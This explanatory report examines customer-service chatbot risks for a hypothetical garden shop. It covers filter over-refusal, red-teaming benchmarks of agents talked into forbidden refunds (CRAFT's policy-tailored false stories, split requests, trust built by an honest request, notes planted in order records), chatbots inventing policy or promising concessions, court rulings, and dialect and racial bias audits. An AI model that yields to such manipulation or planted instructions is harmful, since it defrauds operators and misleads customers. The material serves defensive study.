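Models now rarely refuse harmless requests. *Section 8* gives refusal rates of 0.06% for Mythos Preview, 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview failed on harmful requests more often than Opus 4.6, so a low refusal rate isn't enough to recommend a model. Separate filters can be stricter. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that the filters on its Fable 5.1 model would continue to block some harmless uses because it had chosen a wide safety margin against cyberattacks.

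For a shop, even a small error rate matters because nearly all customers are honest. Suppose Larkfield receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 100 are attempts at misuse. A filter that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages will stop 95 bad messages and 999 good ones. About 91% of the messages it blocks will come from legitimate customers.

Larkfield's customers also have good reasons to use alarming words. They ask how to kill brambles, whether slug pellets will poison a dog, and which blade cuts best. A filter that blocks the dog owner's question withholds safety information from someone who may need it quickly. Larkfield should test its filters on real customer questions as well as on attacks, and give customers a way to reach a person when a filter blocks their message.

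### Pranks and warnings

CX Foundation called Chipotle's trouble "a minor embarrassment" at most, and reserved serious concern for cases involving prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Information Age similarly described the risks to businesses as reputational, and said customers were manipulating chatbots that had served them badly. That fairly describes the DPD case, in which Beauchamp asked for the poem and the swearing, and other customers saw them only because he posted them.

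The same weakness can do more damage when a chatbot has tools such as email. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that a researcher got customer service chatbots to send phishing emails from the companies' own addresses. Even without tools, a chatbot can cause trouble by making promises. Gizmodo reported that a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot offered a customer a car for a dollar.

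Still, getting a chatbot to write a rude poem is a poor test of how it would handle a refund. A chatbot that swears may have no tools to misuse, and the plugin experiments showed that tools can be badly protected even when a chatbot stays politely on topic. An operator embarrassed online by its chatbot's output has reason to suspect that nobody tested the chatbot properly, and should check its tools separately.

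The prank explanation is weakest when the user is a child. FoloToy, the company OpenAI suspended, sold a teddy bear called Kumma that used a language model. Guy and Jiang report in *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* that FoloToy withdrew Kumma and its other AI toys after researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that the bear would discuss sexual fetishes and how to light a match. The researchers were deliberately testing the bear, and 80 Level thought children were unlikely to ask such questions. But a child who did ask would not be trying to embarrass the company, and might act on the answer.

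Kumma was a toy, but shops have young visitors too. Unless Larkfield's chatbot checks ages, it can't distinguish a child asking about garden chemicals from an adult, so its answers have to be safe for both.

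## Unauthorised refunds, discounts and promises

Swearing is out of place in any conversation with Larkfield's chatbot, but a refund can be right for one customer and fraudulent for another. Suppose Nadia's hedge trimmer arrives with a cracked handle, she reports it within Larkfield's 30-day limit, and the chatbot refunds her. Another customer asks for the same refund in almost the same words, but his 30 days ran out in the spring. If the chatbot pays him, it makes the same tool call for the same amount, and a filter for harmful language flags neither chat.

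The difference lies in facts outside the message. Larkfield's records contain some of them, such as the delivery date, the price and any earlier refund. Only the customer knows others, such as whether the handle is cracked. Someone who lies about the handle can cheat Larkfield even if the chatbot follows every rule, just as he could if he were dealing with a human employee. An unauthorised refund is a different failure, in which the chatbot pays a refund that Larkfield's rules forbid.

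### Promises and payments

A chatbot that has a refund tool can issue a refund before anyone at the company reads the chat. Without one, it can still tell a customer that it has approved a refund, but that is only a promise, and someone at the company has to decide what to do about it.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a case, known from a social media post, in which a customer persuaded a small British business's chatbot to offer an 80% discount. The chatbot generated a discount code, but the checkout rejected it because the chatbot couldn't issue valid codes. The customer then paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. If the chatbot had been able to create valid codes, the order might have shipped at a fifth of the price.

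In the best-known case, from December 2023, the chatbot of a US Chevrolet dealership "agreed" to sell a new car for one dollar after a customer negotiated the price down, according to The Decoder. The customer had manipulated the chatbot, and no sale resulted. Companies find it harder to dismiss cases in which honest customers act on what a chatbot tells them, as Cursor's did when its support bot invented a policy.

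### Attackers who know the policy

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested whether customers could talk an agent into actions its policy forbids. They started from tau-bench, an older test in which one language model plays a customer who isn't trying to cheat, and another serves that customer using tools, a database and the written policy of an airline or a shop. To find requests a cheat might make, the researchers ran an agent without any policy and noted which of its actions the policy would have forbidden, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. This gave them 20 airline tasks, and they added 30 retail tasks to form a new test, tau-break. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action in the simulated database.

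The attacker, CRAFT, is a team of language models. One reads the company's policy and finds the rules that would block the request, others plan a false story that would satisfy those rules, and the last talks to the customer service agent. CRAFT exploits an agent that takes the customer's word for something the airline could look up, such as whether the customer bought insurance.

With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of runs on the airline tasks. Simulated customers who asked for the same things without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%. Emotional pressure succeeded in 50.0%, and a well-known general jailbreak in 35.0%. Without the member that reads the policy, CRAFT succeeded in 55.0%. The researchers list the attacker's full access to the policy as a limitation. Such access is realistic when an airline or shop publishes its refund rules, but less so for internal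 rules, such as the amount above which a manager must approve a refund.

The 42.5% is arguably more worrying, because an agent that breaks its own policy that often for people with no plan is unreliable even without attackers.

The retail tasks tested a simpler rule. The researchers required the agent to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action and gave it a tool for doing so. GPT-4o did much better here. CRAFT got it to skip the check in 3 of 120 runs (2.5%), and plain requests never did. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 skipped the check in 31.7% of runs under CRAFT and in 18.3% when the customer merely asked. Ordinary code could prevent all of these failures by keeping the order tools locked until the check has passed.

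Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences, all of which add text to the agent's input. Telling the agent that the policy outranks the customer's messages helped little. Wallace and colleagues had similarly found that describing such a ranking to a model works far less well than training the model to follow it. Repeating the policy before every reply helped more, and repeating only the relevant parts helped most. But even against the best defence, CRAFT succeeded on more than 80% of tasks, averaged over five models, when it had four tries at each.

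### Concessions from ten kinds of business

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, December 2025) tested whether models would promise customers concessions they didn't deserve. The benchmark has 100 scripts, each with a customer seeking such a concession from one of ten kinds of business. Five models each wrote a single reply to every script, without tools. Two models then scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the attack, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

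Manipulation succeeded most often against airline support, at about 56%, followed by the hotel front desk at 28%. The bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline were between 13% and 17%, and the lowest domains, including the second-hand marketplace and the healthcare portal, were between 2% and 6%. Each business had only ten scripts on average, so the airline's high rate may be due as much to those scripts as to airlines themselves. Airline tasks were also easier to attack than retail tasks in tau-break, but the two sets tested different rules, so this is weak evidence that airline support is more vulnerable.

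The most effective technique split a request into parts that each looked harmless. It worked about 26% of the time.

Newer models were not necessarily safer. After adjusting for differences between businesses and judges, Zhang puts the attack success rate at 22.5% against GPT-5 and 8.5% against GPT-4o, which is more than a year older. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 is better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Attacks succeeded most often against DeepSeek v3.2 (26.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.1 (6.5%). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were also the judges, so each graded some of its own replies, although both ranked the attack techniques in the same order.

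A company can't use these percentages to estimate how much money it would lose. An agent might agree to a request in its first reply but refuse after looking up the order, or refuse at first but give in when the user argues. Zhang's test allows the agent only one reply and no tools, so it can't detect either change.

### Financial fraud as the exception

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested newer models, again with access to tools. The platform simulates 14 kinds of workplace, including a customer service department where an agent can issue refunds and store credit by itself. The department's policy caps store credit at $100 per incident and $150 per day, and sends returns above $750 for an item or $1,500 for an order to a manager. The researchers acknowledge that real companies usually require a person to approve costly actions. They removed that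 requirement because they expect companies to relax it over time.

They tested six kinds of harm, first by having the attacker state the harmful goal openly. In five of them, no model carried out a single request:

- disclosing personal data
- bulk actions such as mass cancellations
- acting on other customers' accounts
- sending abusive messages
- inventing company policy

The exception was financial fraud, which covers refunds, credits and returns that break the company's rules. The researchers then repeated the tests with optimised attacks, which another AI agent had revised over several rounds. The table gives the share of financial fraud attempts that succeeded. It also names the framework, which is the software that runs the model's tool calls and adds its own instructions.

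| Model | Framework | Plain request | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 25.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.0% | 25.0% |
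| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 95.0% success rate is much higher than the rate to expect from an ordinary customer attempting fraud, because the researchers developed every attack against GPT-5.1, revised it up to ten times and kept only those that worked. It measures how well proven attacks transfer to closely related models. Attacks developed against Claude might have produced a different ranking. The rates also differ in steps of five percentage points, so there were probably only about 20 fraud tasks.

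Still, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one framework, while a quarter of attacks succeeded in another, so an operator who reads that a model is resistant needs to know which framework it was running in. GPT-OSS-120B's low figure isn't reassuring either, because it rarely refused across the customer service tests, and many attacks failed only because it couldn't carry them out.

Chen and colleagues attribute the exception to the ambiguity of refunds. The agent makes the same tool call for an honest customer and a cheat, and it can't tell them apart without checking the policy's limits. This explains why models comply, but comparing the amount with the limit removes the ambiguity in many of the cases. In one, an honest customer asked for a small credit because a parcel was late. An attacker had planted notes in the order's records claiming that managers had approved a larger sum. Gemini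 3 Pro found the notes and granted $325. Deciding whether a late parcel deserves a credit takes judgment, but the model could have looked up the $100 cap and seen that $325 exceeded it. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the cap.

The GPT models were less likely to make fraudulent payments when the attacker planted notes than when the attacker was the customer in the chat. Against GPT-5.4, 17.6% of planted-note attacks succeeded, compared with 95.0% of attacks by the customer.

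### What newer models have changed

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), released in November, is the most recent of these tests. It simulates a shop whose policy explicitly forbids what each attacker wants, but the attacker can't see the policy. In one task, a customer wants a refund issued as a new gift card and sent to an outside email address, without the required approval. A refund to a gift card already on the account would be allowed. Once the attacker runs out of arguments, they ask for whatever the policy does allow, and the agent has to provide it.

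An agent fails if it takes a forbidden action or leaves the records in the wrong state, so refusing the legitimate request at the end also counts as a failure. The failure rates below are therefore higher than the rates of fraud.

| Model | Plain attempt | Adaptive story and persuasion | Same, after an unrelated honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
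| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |

In the last column, the customer made a legitimate, unrelated request and had it granted before starting the attack in the same chat. Every model did worse, by 17 points on average, which Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute to trust built by the honest request. They also sent two of the models the full policy again just before the attack, but this made almost no difference (50.4% failures without the reminder, 51.3% with it). Forgetting the policy can't be the main problem for these two models, though reminders had helped the older ones that Nakash and colleagues tested.

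The researchers tested two further defences on the attacks in the middle column. One used fixed code to check each proposed action against the policy, and cut failures by 8 points on average. The other had a second model read the whole conversation before allowing an action, and cut them by 9. With either defence, agents still failed in about 30% of attacks. The code was limited because it had access only to the database and the proposed action, not the conversation, and because blocking a bad refund doesn't make an agent complete a good one. But it interfered less with honest customers' requests than the second model did. On a measure that rewards an agent for both refusing attacks and completing related honest tasks, the code raised the scores of all six models tested, while the second model slightly lowered two.

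Newer models have made some of the 2025 results outdated. GPT-4o's 70.0% on the airline tasks and Qwen2.5's tendency to skip authentication are weak evidence of how a chatbot launched today would behave. Plain requests also seem to work less often, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. GPT-4o granted 42.5% of them in tau-break, while the three 2026 models in TACT-Bench failed on 12% to 22% of plain attempts, even with a stricter definition of failure. Claude Opus 4.6's results also show that a capable agent can resist most attacks.

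All six models in TACT-Bench still show a gap between plain and tailored attacks, so a company that tests its chatbot only by asking for undeserved refunds will underestimate the risk. None of these tests included a model as new as GPT-6 Astra, and the figures for newer models may be lower.

### How repeated attempts add up

As with GPT-5-Mini and GLM 5.2, small chances add up when a customer can keep opening new chats. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

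1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A chatbot that refuses 19 out of 20 requests for improper refunds will probably pay somebody who asks 20 times.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot always refuses half of the forbidden refunds and grants each of the others 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but someone who picks one forbidden refund at random and asks for it 20 times has a ½ × (1 − 0.9²⁰) chance of getting it, or about 44%. Putting an average rate into the formula overstates the risk whenever some requests are harder than others. The formula can also understate the risk if an attacker learns from each refusal, or overstate it if the operator sends customers to a human after three refusals.

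Tau-break's results show the effect of uneven difficulty. Nakash and colleagues ran each attack n = 4 times and counted the successes, c. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of the four runs succeeded, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Averaged over all tasks, pass@1 is the ordinary attack success rate, and pass@4 is the share of tasks on which at least one of the four runs succeeded. Because pass@k is calculated separately for each task, it doesn't assume that all tasks are equally hard.

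On the 20 airline tasks, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in 70.0% of single attempts (pass@1). If four attempts at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴). Instead, CRAFT succeeded at least once on 17 tasks, a pass@4 of 85.0%, and failed all four times on the other three. For plain requests, the same formula gives 89%, but the actual pass@4 was 60.0%.

The average number of successes matters more for Larkfield's finances than the chance of at least one. That average is k × p, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 2,000 people try a trick that works 5% of the time, Larkfield can expect to pay about 100 improper refunds. Tricks do spread, as the instructions for the Instagram takeovers did on Telegram, which is one reason to limit what a chatbot may pay out in a day.

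### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can reverse some payments, but it may have to honour its chatbot's promises. The case cited most often involves Air Canada. Nobody manipulated the airline's chatbot, although the case is often listed with the one-dollar car as an example of manipulation.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, described how Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference. An employee later admitted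 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt had asked an honest question, and the wrong answer may not have come from a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and a scripted one could have given the same outdated or mistaken answer.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part against another.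 The tickets would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, so the tribunal awarded the $650.88 that Moffatt had paid above that. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed automated tools. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract without submitting them, so a better-prepared company might do better.

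The Decoder suggested that a court might hold the Chevrolet dealership to its one-dollar price by the same reasoning. That seems unlikely. Moffatt won because he reasonably relied on a plausible answer and lost money as a result. A customer who talks a chatbot into a one-dollar price knows how they got it, and loses nothing if the dealer refuses to honour it.

A customer may also have a claim under contract law. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses apparent authority, the principle that a company may have to honour a deal made by someone it allowed to appear to act for it. The principle would help a customer who accepted an ordinary 10% discount more than one who bargained for 80%.

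### Rulings since Moffatt

In May 2026 a German court also held a company responsible for its chatbot's false statements. The chatbot of Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, falsely described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, notes that the rest of the website never made this claim. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct rather than a third party's, and so found that the company had breached competition law. The ruling is not final. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

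A Chinese court, by contrast, did not hold a provider to an actual promise made by its AI app. A man had asked the app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court did not regard the promise as an expression of the provider's intent, and that a provider is liable for an error only if it was at fault.

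These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Canadian and German cases concern false information that a company's chatbot gave about the company itself, while the Chinese case concerns an absurd offer from a general AI app. A believable discount offered by a shop's chatbot falls between the two, and none of the three rulings settles it.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. It suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable, without proof of fault, for what their chatbots say. That would go further than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care, though it based this on little more than the chatbot's wrong answer.

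The Volokh Conspiracy (2024), a law blog, describes an American lawsuit against the publishing platform Substack that raised the question of reliance. The plaintiff said Substack's support chatbot had assured him that the company would respond to complaints, and that he had filed a new criminal complaint because of that assurance. Substack argued that he had not shown that he acted to his detriment because of any promise.

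A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper. The company may still present evidence about causation and the other side's share of the fault, so it could presumably show a court how a customer had manipulated the chatbot.

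## Worse service and advice for some groups of customers

Air Canada's chatbot could have given anyone who asked about bereavement fares the wrong answer it gave Jake Moffatt. Other chatbots give wrong or unhelpful answers more often to some groups of customers than to others. This can happen when customers just write the way they normally do or mention who they are. Most documented bias appears this way, without any manipulation.

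### One question in two dialects

Suppose Nadia asks Larkfield's chatbot, "Is this trimmer safe to use in the rain?" and Curtis, who writes in African American English, asks, "This trimmer safe to use in the rain?" Leaving out "is" follows a regular rule of his dialect, and the two questions mean the same thing. The chatbot gives Nadia the safety warning from the product page, but it gives Curtis links to other trimmers.

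This is a quality-of-service harm, meaning that a system works less well for some groups than for others. The term applies whatever the cause.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Larkfield would be doing this if it used the system prompt to make the chatbot put less effort into helping customers who seemed to be Black. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, Larkfield's software might send the model only complete sentences in standard English and treat everything else as a product search. That rule doesn't mention race, but it would fail customers like Curtis more often, and Larkfield could hardly justify it if ordinary software could interpret his messages.

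Disparate treatment and disparate impact are terms from American discrimination law, and the same system can involve both. Curtis can't tell from the reply he received whether either applies.

### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit changes only a sign of identity, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Fair housing groups in the United States have long used the same idea, sending pairs of testers with similar needs but different races to the same estate agent to see whether the agent shows them the same homes.

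Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, divide an audit of a chatbot into five steps. Applied to Larkfield, they would look like this:

1. Choose the chatbot and a way to reach it. Testing the live chatbot includes its instructions, retrieval and filters. A copy is faster to test but may behave differently.
2. Collect questions that real customers ask.
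3. Write versions of each question that differ only in the sign of identity.
4. Define a good answer, then send every version to the chatbot, more than once if its replies vary.
5. Score the replies and compare the versions.

Comparing scores question by question works best because a hard question lowers both scores and so doesn't distort the difference between them. If aᵢ is the score for question i in standard English and bᵢ is its score in a dialect, the auditor averages aᵢ − bᵢ over all the questions. A statistical test then estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce an average that large.

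The third step is easy to get wrong. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English, along with versions in standard English. The models associated the writers of the original tweets with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. But Harvey and colleagues examined the pairs and found that the people who wrote the standard versions had also made the tweets more formal. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the standard version, so the models may have been reacting partly to the swearing.

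### The audit of Amazon's Rufus

Harvey and colleagues at Cornell University published their audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in June 2025. They started with 30 questions that Amazon had either suggested or reported customers asking. Most were general, such as which wireless outdoor speakers are best. Six were about a particular product, such as whether a jacket was machine washable, and three were about the customer's own orders.

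The researchers used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English according to grammatical rules documented by linguists, to produce versions of each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less formal in stages, putting it in lower case, then removing the punctuation, and finally adding typing errors such as doubled or swapped letters. Counting standard English and the unaltered versions, each question had four forms in each of six varieties of English, for a total of 720 prompts.

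The researchers entered all of these by hand in Amazon's app and cleared the chat history each time. They sent each prompt once, because Rufus gave the same reply whenever they repeated one. They then marked the replies for two faults:

- **Unsureness:** Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information.
- **Incorrectness:** Rufus got a fact wrong. For a question about a particular product, a correct reply had to point to relevant text on the product page. For a question about an order, it had to link to the customer's orders.

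Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. It gave wrong answers significantly more often to prompts in those two dialects and in African American English. The researchers report no such differences for Appalachian or Chicano English, but the Chicano English result doesn't show that Rufus serves those speakers equally well, because Multi-VALUE left many of those prompts identical to the originals.

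Typing errors increased the gap. Rufus could often understand misspelt questions in standard English, but it was less able to do so in the other varieties. When questions contained typing errors, those in Singaporean English got significantly more wrong answers than those in standard English.

Many of the failures occurred when a question about a particular product lacked the verb "to be", as questions often do in African American and Singaporean English. Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%) when the verb was included, but in 25 of 36 cases (69%) when it was missing. Each time, it searched for other products instead of answering, as Larkfield's chatbot did with Curtis. Some prompts without the verb also contained other changes, such as "this here jacket", but the gap is so large, and the failure so uniform, that the missing verb is probably the main cause. Harvey and colleagues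 think Amazon could greatly improve the service by training Rufus to handle such common patterns.

They also built a copy of Rufus, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online as Amazon's. They couldn't check whether its answers were correct, because it had no access to Amazon's products. But it agreed with the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on when to give an unsure answer, and it also did worse in the dialects. This suggests that the problem wasn't limited to Amazon's model.

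The 69% comes from dialect prompts written by a program, so it is not the rate at which Black or Singaporean customers got wrong answers. Real customers may leave out "is" only some of the time, or switch to standard English when writing to a company. Harvey and colleagues therefore claim to have found bias against text in these dialects, not against the people who speak them. Amazon was also still developing Rufus at the time, so the chatbot's current failure rate may be quite different.

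The audit shows that a model's reply can depend on wording that shouldn't matter, which is one link between bias and manipulation. Attackers look for such wording, but Curtis uses it without trying to change the reply. The audit doesn't show that easily manipulated chatbots are also more biased, since Harvey and colleagues used no attacks and tested only one commercial chatbot.

### From names to stated identities

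Earlier audits often used names. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), the Stanford researchers Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. The advice tended to disadvantage people whose names suggested they were women or from a racial minority, and it was worst for names associated with Black women. Including a relevant number in the question could counteract the bias. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. The names also belonged to the person the advice was about rather than the person asking, so the test is closer to an employee asking for a loan recommendation than to a customer asking for help.

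In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models respond differently when users state their identity than when they only suggest it through dialect. They gave 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics to two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In three versions of the request, the user wrote in standard English and said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, he said nothing about himself and wrote the instruction in standard, African American or Singaporean English.

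Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. This difference almost disappeared when the user wrote in African American English instead of stating his race. Haq and Saldías call this effect a "dialect jailbreak".

The name is misleading, because writing in African American English didn't get users better treatment than writing in standard English. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which Haq and Saldías counted as refusals because the user still didn't get a sentence. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when he wrote in African American English, and 95 times when he wrote in standard English and didn't mention his identity. Stating an identity made the treatment worse. Singaporean English did have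 an advantage, with only 16 evasions. The sentences also didn't ask for anything dangerous, so the experiment can't show whether a dialect helps anyone get past a model's refusal training.

The models also replied slightly more negatively to users who wrote in dialect. For example, they were vague about the "legal trouble" of Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman, when users said they were Black or Singaporean, but mentioned his conviction or prison sentence when users wrote in dialect. The replies to dialect were harsher but arguably more useful.

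### Why dialect and stated identity have different effects

Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models cautious about explicit words for a group, such as when a user says he is Black. Users who write in African American English usually don't include such words. Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues found that models said fairly positive things about African Americans when a question mentioned race, yet associated the dialect with negative traits. Developers may have taught these models what not to say about a group without changing how the models respond to the way its members write.

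Another explanation is that models are trained on few questions phrased like Curtis's. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters meant to remove low-quality or toxic text also remove it. They also cite evidence that reward models, which rate a model's answers during training, often give standard English higher scores.

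Lack of practice explains the Rufus audit better, since Rufus misunderstood the question and showed no sign of hostility or caution. Caution is a weaker explanation for Gemma's evasions than it seems, since a request for the full prompt could mean that an unfinished sentence confused Gemma. But Gemma responded normally to many of the same sentences in other versions, so the stated identity evidently made a difference.

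### Racial steering in housing advice

Stating a race doesn't always make a model careful. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (June 2026), Samad, Lam and colleagues tested models for racial steering, the practice of directing home buyers to different areas because of their race. The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids estate agents to do this. The researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination.

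The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a home buyer who was Black, Hispanic, White or of unstated race. The first version of the request gave only this information. The second added one of four sets of preferences, such as a short commute or a safe area for a family. The third also asked the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. They ran each combination 20 times and collected 20,160 responses.

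To measure steering, the researchers ranked each city's zip codes in two ways for each race: by how often a model recommended them to buyers of that race, and by the share of residents of that race. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when rankings agree. A high positive correlation for Black buyers means that the model mostly recommended areas where many Black people live.

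Even when buyers gave no preferences, at least one model in each city steered buyers of each race towards areas of their own race. Generally only one model per city did this to Black buyers, though more did in Los Angeles. Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that steered. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black buyers with family preferences to mostly Black areas on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. Buyers of other races with the same preferences got mainly North Side areas with better scores.

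In Houston, however, buyers' preferences reversed the steering of Black buyers, and models steered Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas. Having the model infer the buyer's priorities often reduced steering for Black buyers but had mixed effects for other groups. Models mostly recommended White areas to White buyers, but this alone is weak evidence of steering. An earlier audit of GPT-4 found that its recommendations to White buyers closely resembled those it gave when nobody mentioned race.

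Samad and colleagues conclude that auditors can't assume findings from one city apply to another. The models were already old when the study came out and had no internet access, so the results are weak evidence about current property chatbots that search real listings. The Chicago result is still a useful warning for auditors, because a test that gave only the buyer's race could have missed much of the steering, which appeared when the model had to decide what a "family" area meant for a particular buyer.

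### When different signs of identity disagree

All of these audits use a name, dialect or statement to represent a group of people. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues argue in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (first released in January 2026) that these cues are not interchangeable. An auditor who uses names may conclude that a model favours White users, while one who uses dialect may conclude the opposite about the same model.

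The researchers tested this with 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In the prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law. The right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers signalled a user's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female) through first names, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. They also signalled race through dialect, comparing African American English with standard English.

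If the cues to a user's race measured the same thing, they should have changed a model's answers in similar ways. Three lists of names did, and the changes they caused had an average correlation of about 0.99. But the changes caused by dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those caused by other cues to the same race. Models treated Black and White users identified by the same kind of cue more similarly (a correlation of 0.98) than users of one race identified by different kinds (0.66).

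The direction of the bias also varied with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three tasks, at least one pair of cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race did better, and the same was true of gender. Tonneau and colleagues then used the direction that most cues supported in each combination as the reference. An audit with a single cue would have found a different direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. These percentages measure disagreement rather than error, since the majority of cues isn't necessarily right.

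One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't recognise the intended identity. When the researchers asked the models to guess the race of users they had presented as Black, the models answered "Black" at very different rates:

| Sign of identity | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
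| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

Another reason is that each cue changes more than the user's apparent identity. Dialect changes the question's grammar, and an earlier conversation adds length and new subjects. The prompt's reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never guessed that a writer of African American English was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, so it must have been responding to the language itself.

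This weakens the earlier audits' broad conclusions more than their direct findings. The Rufus audit holds up best, because customers who leave out "is" get worse answers whether or not Rufus associates the wording with a race. But the audit can't show how Rufus would treat a Black customer who writes in standard English. Similarly, the Stanford study supports a conclusion only about how the models of 2024 responded to names. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, names produced little or no average difference between Black and White users.

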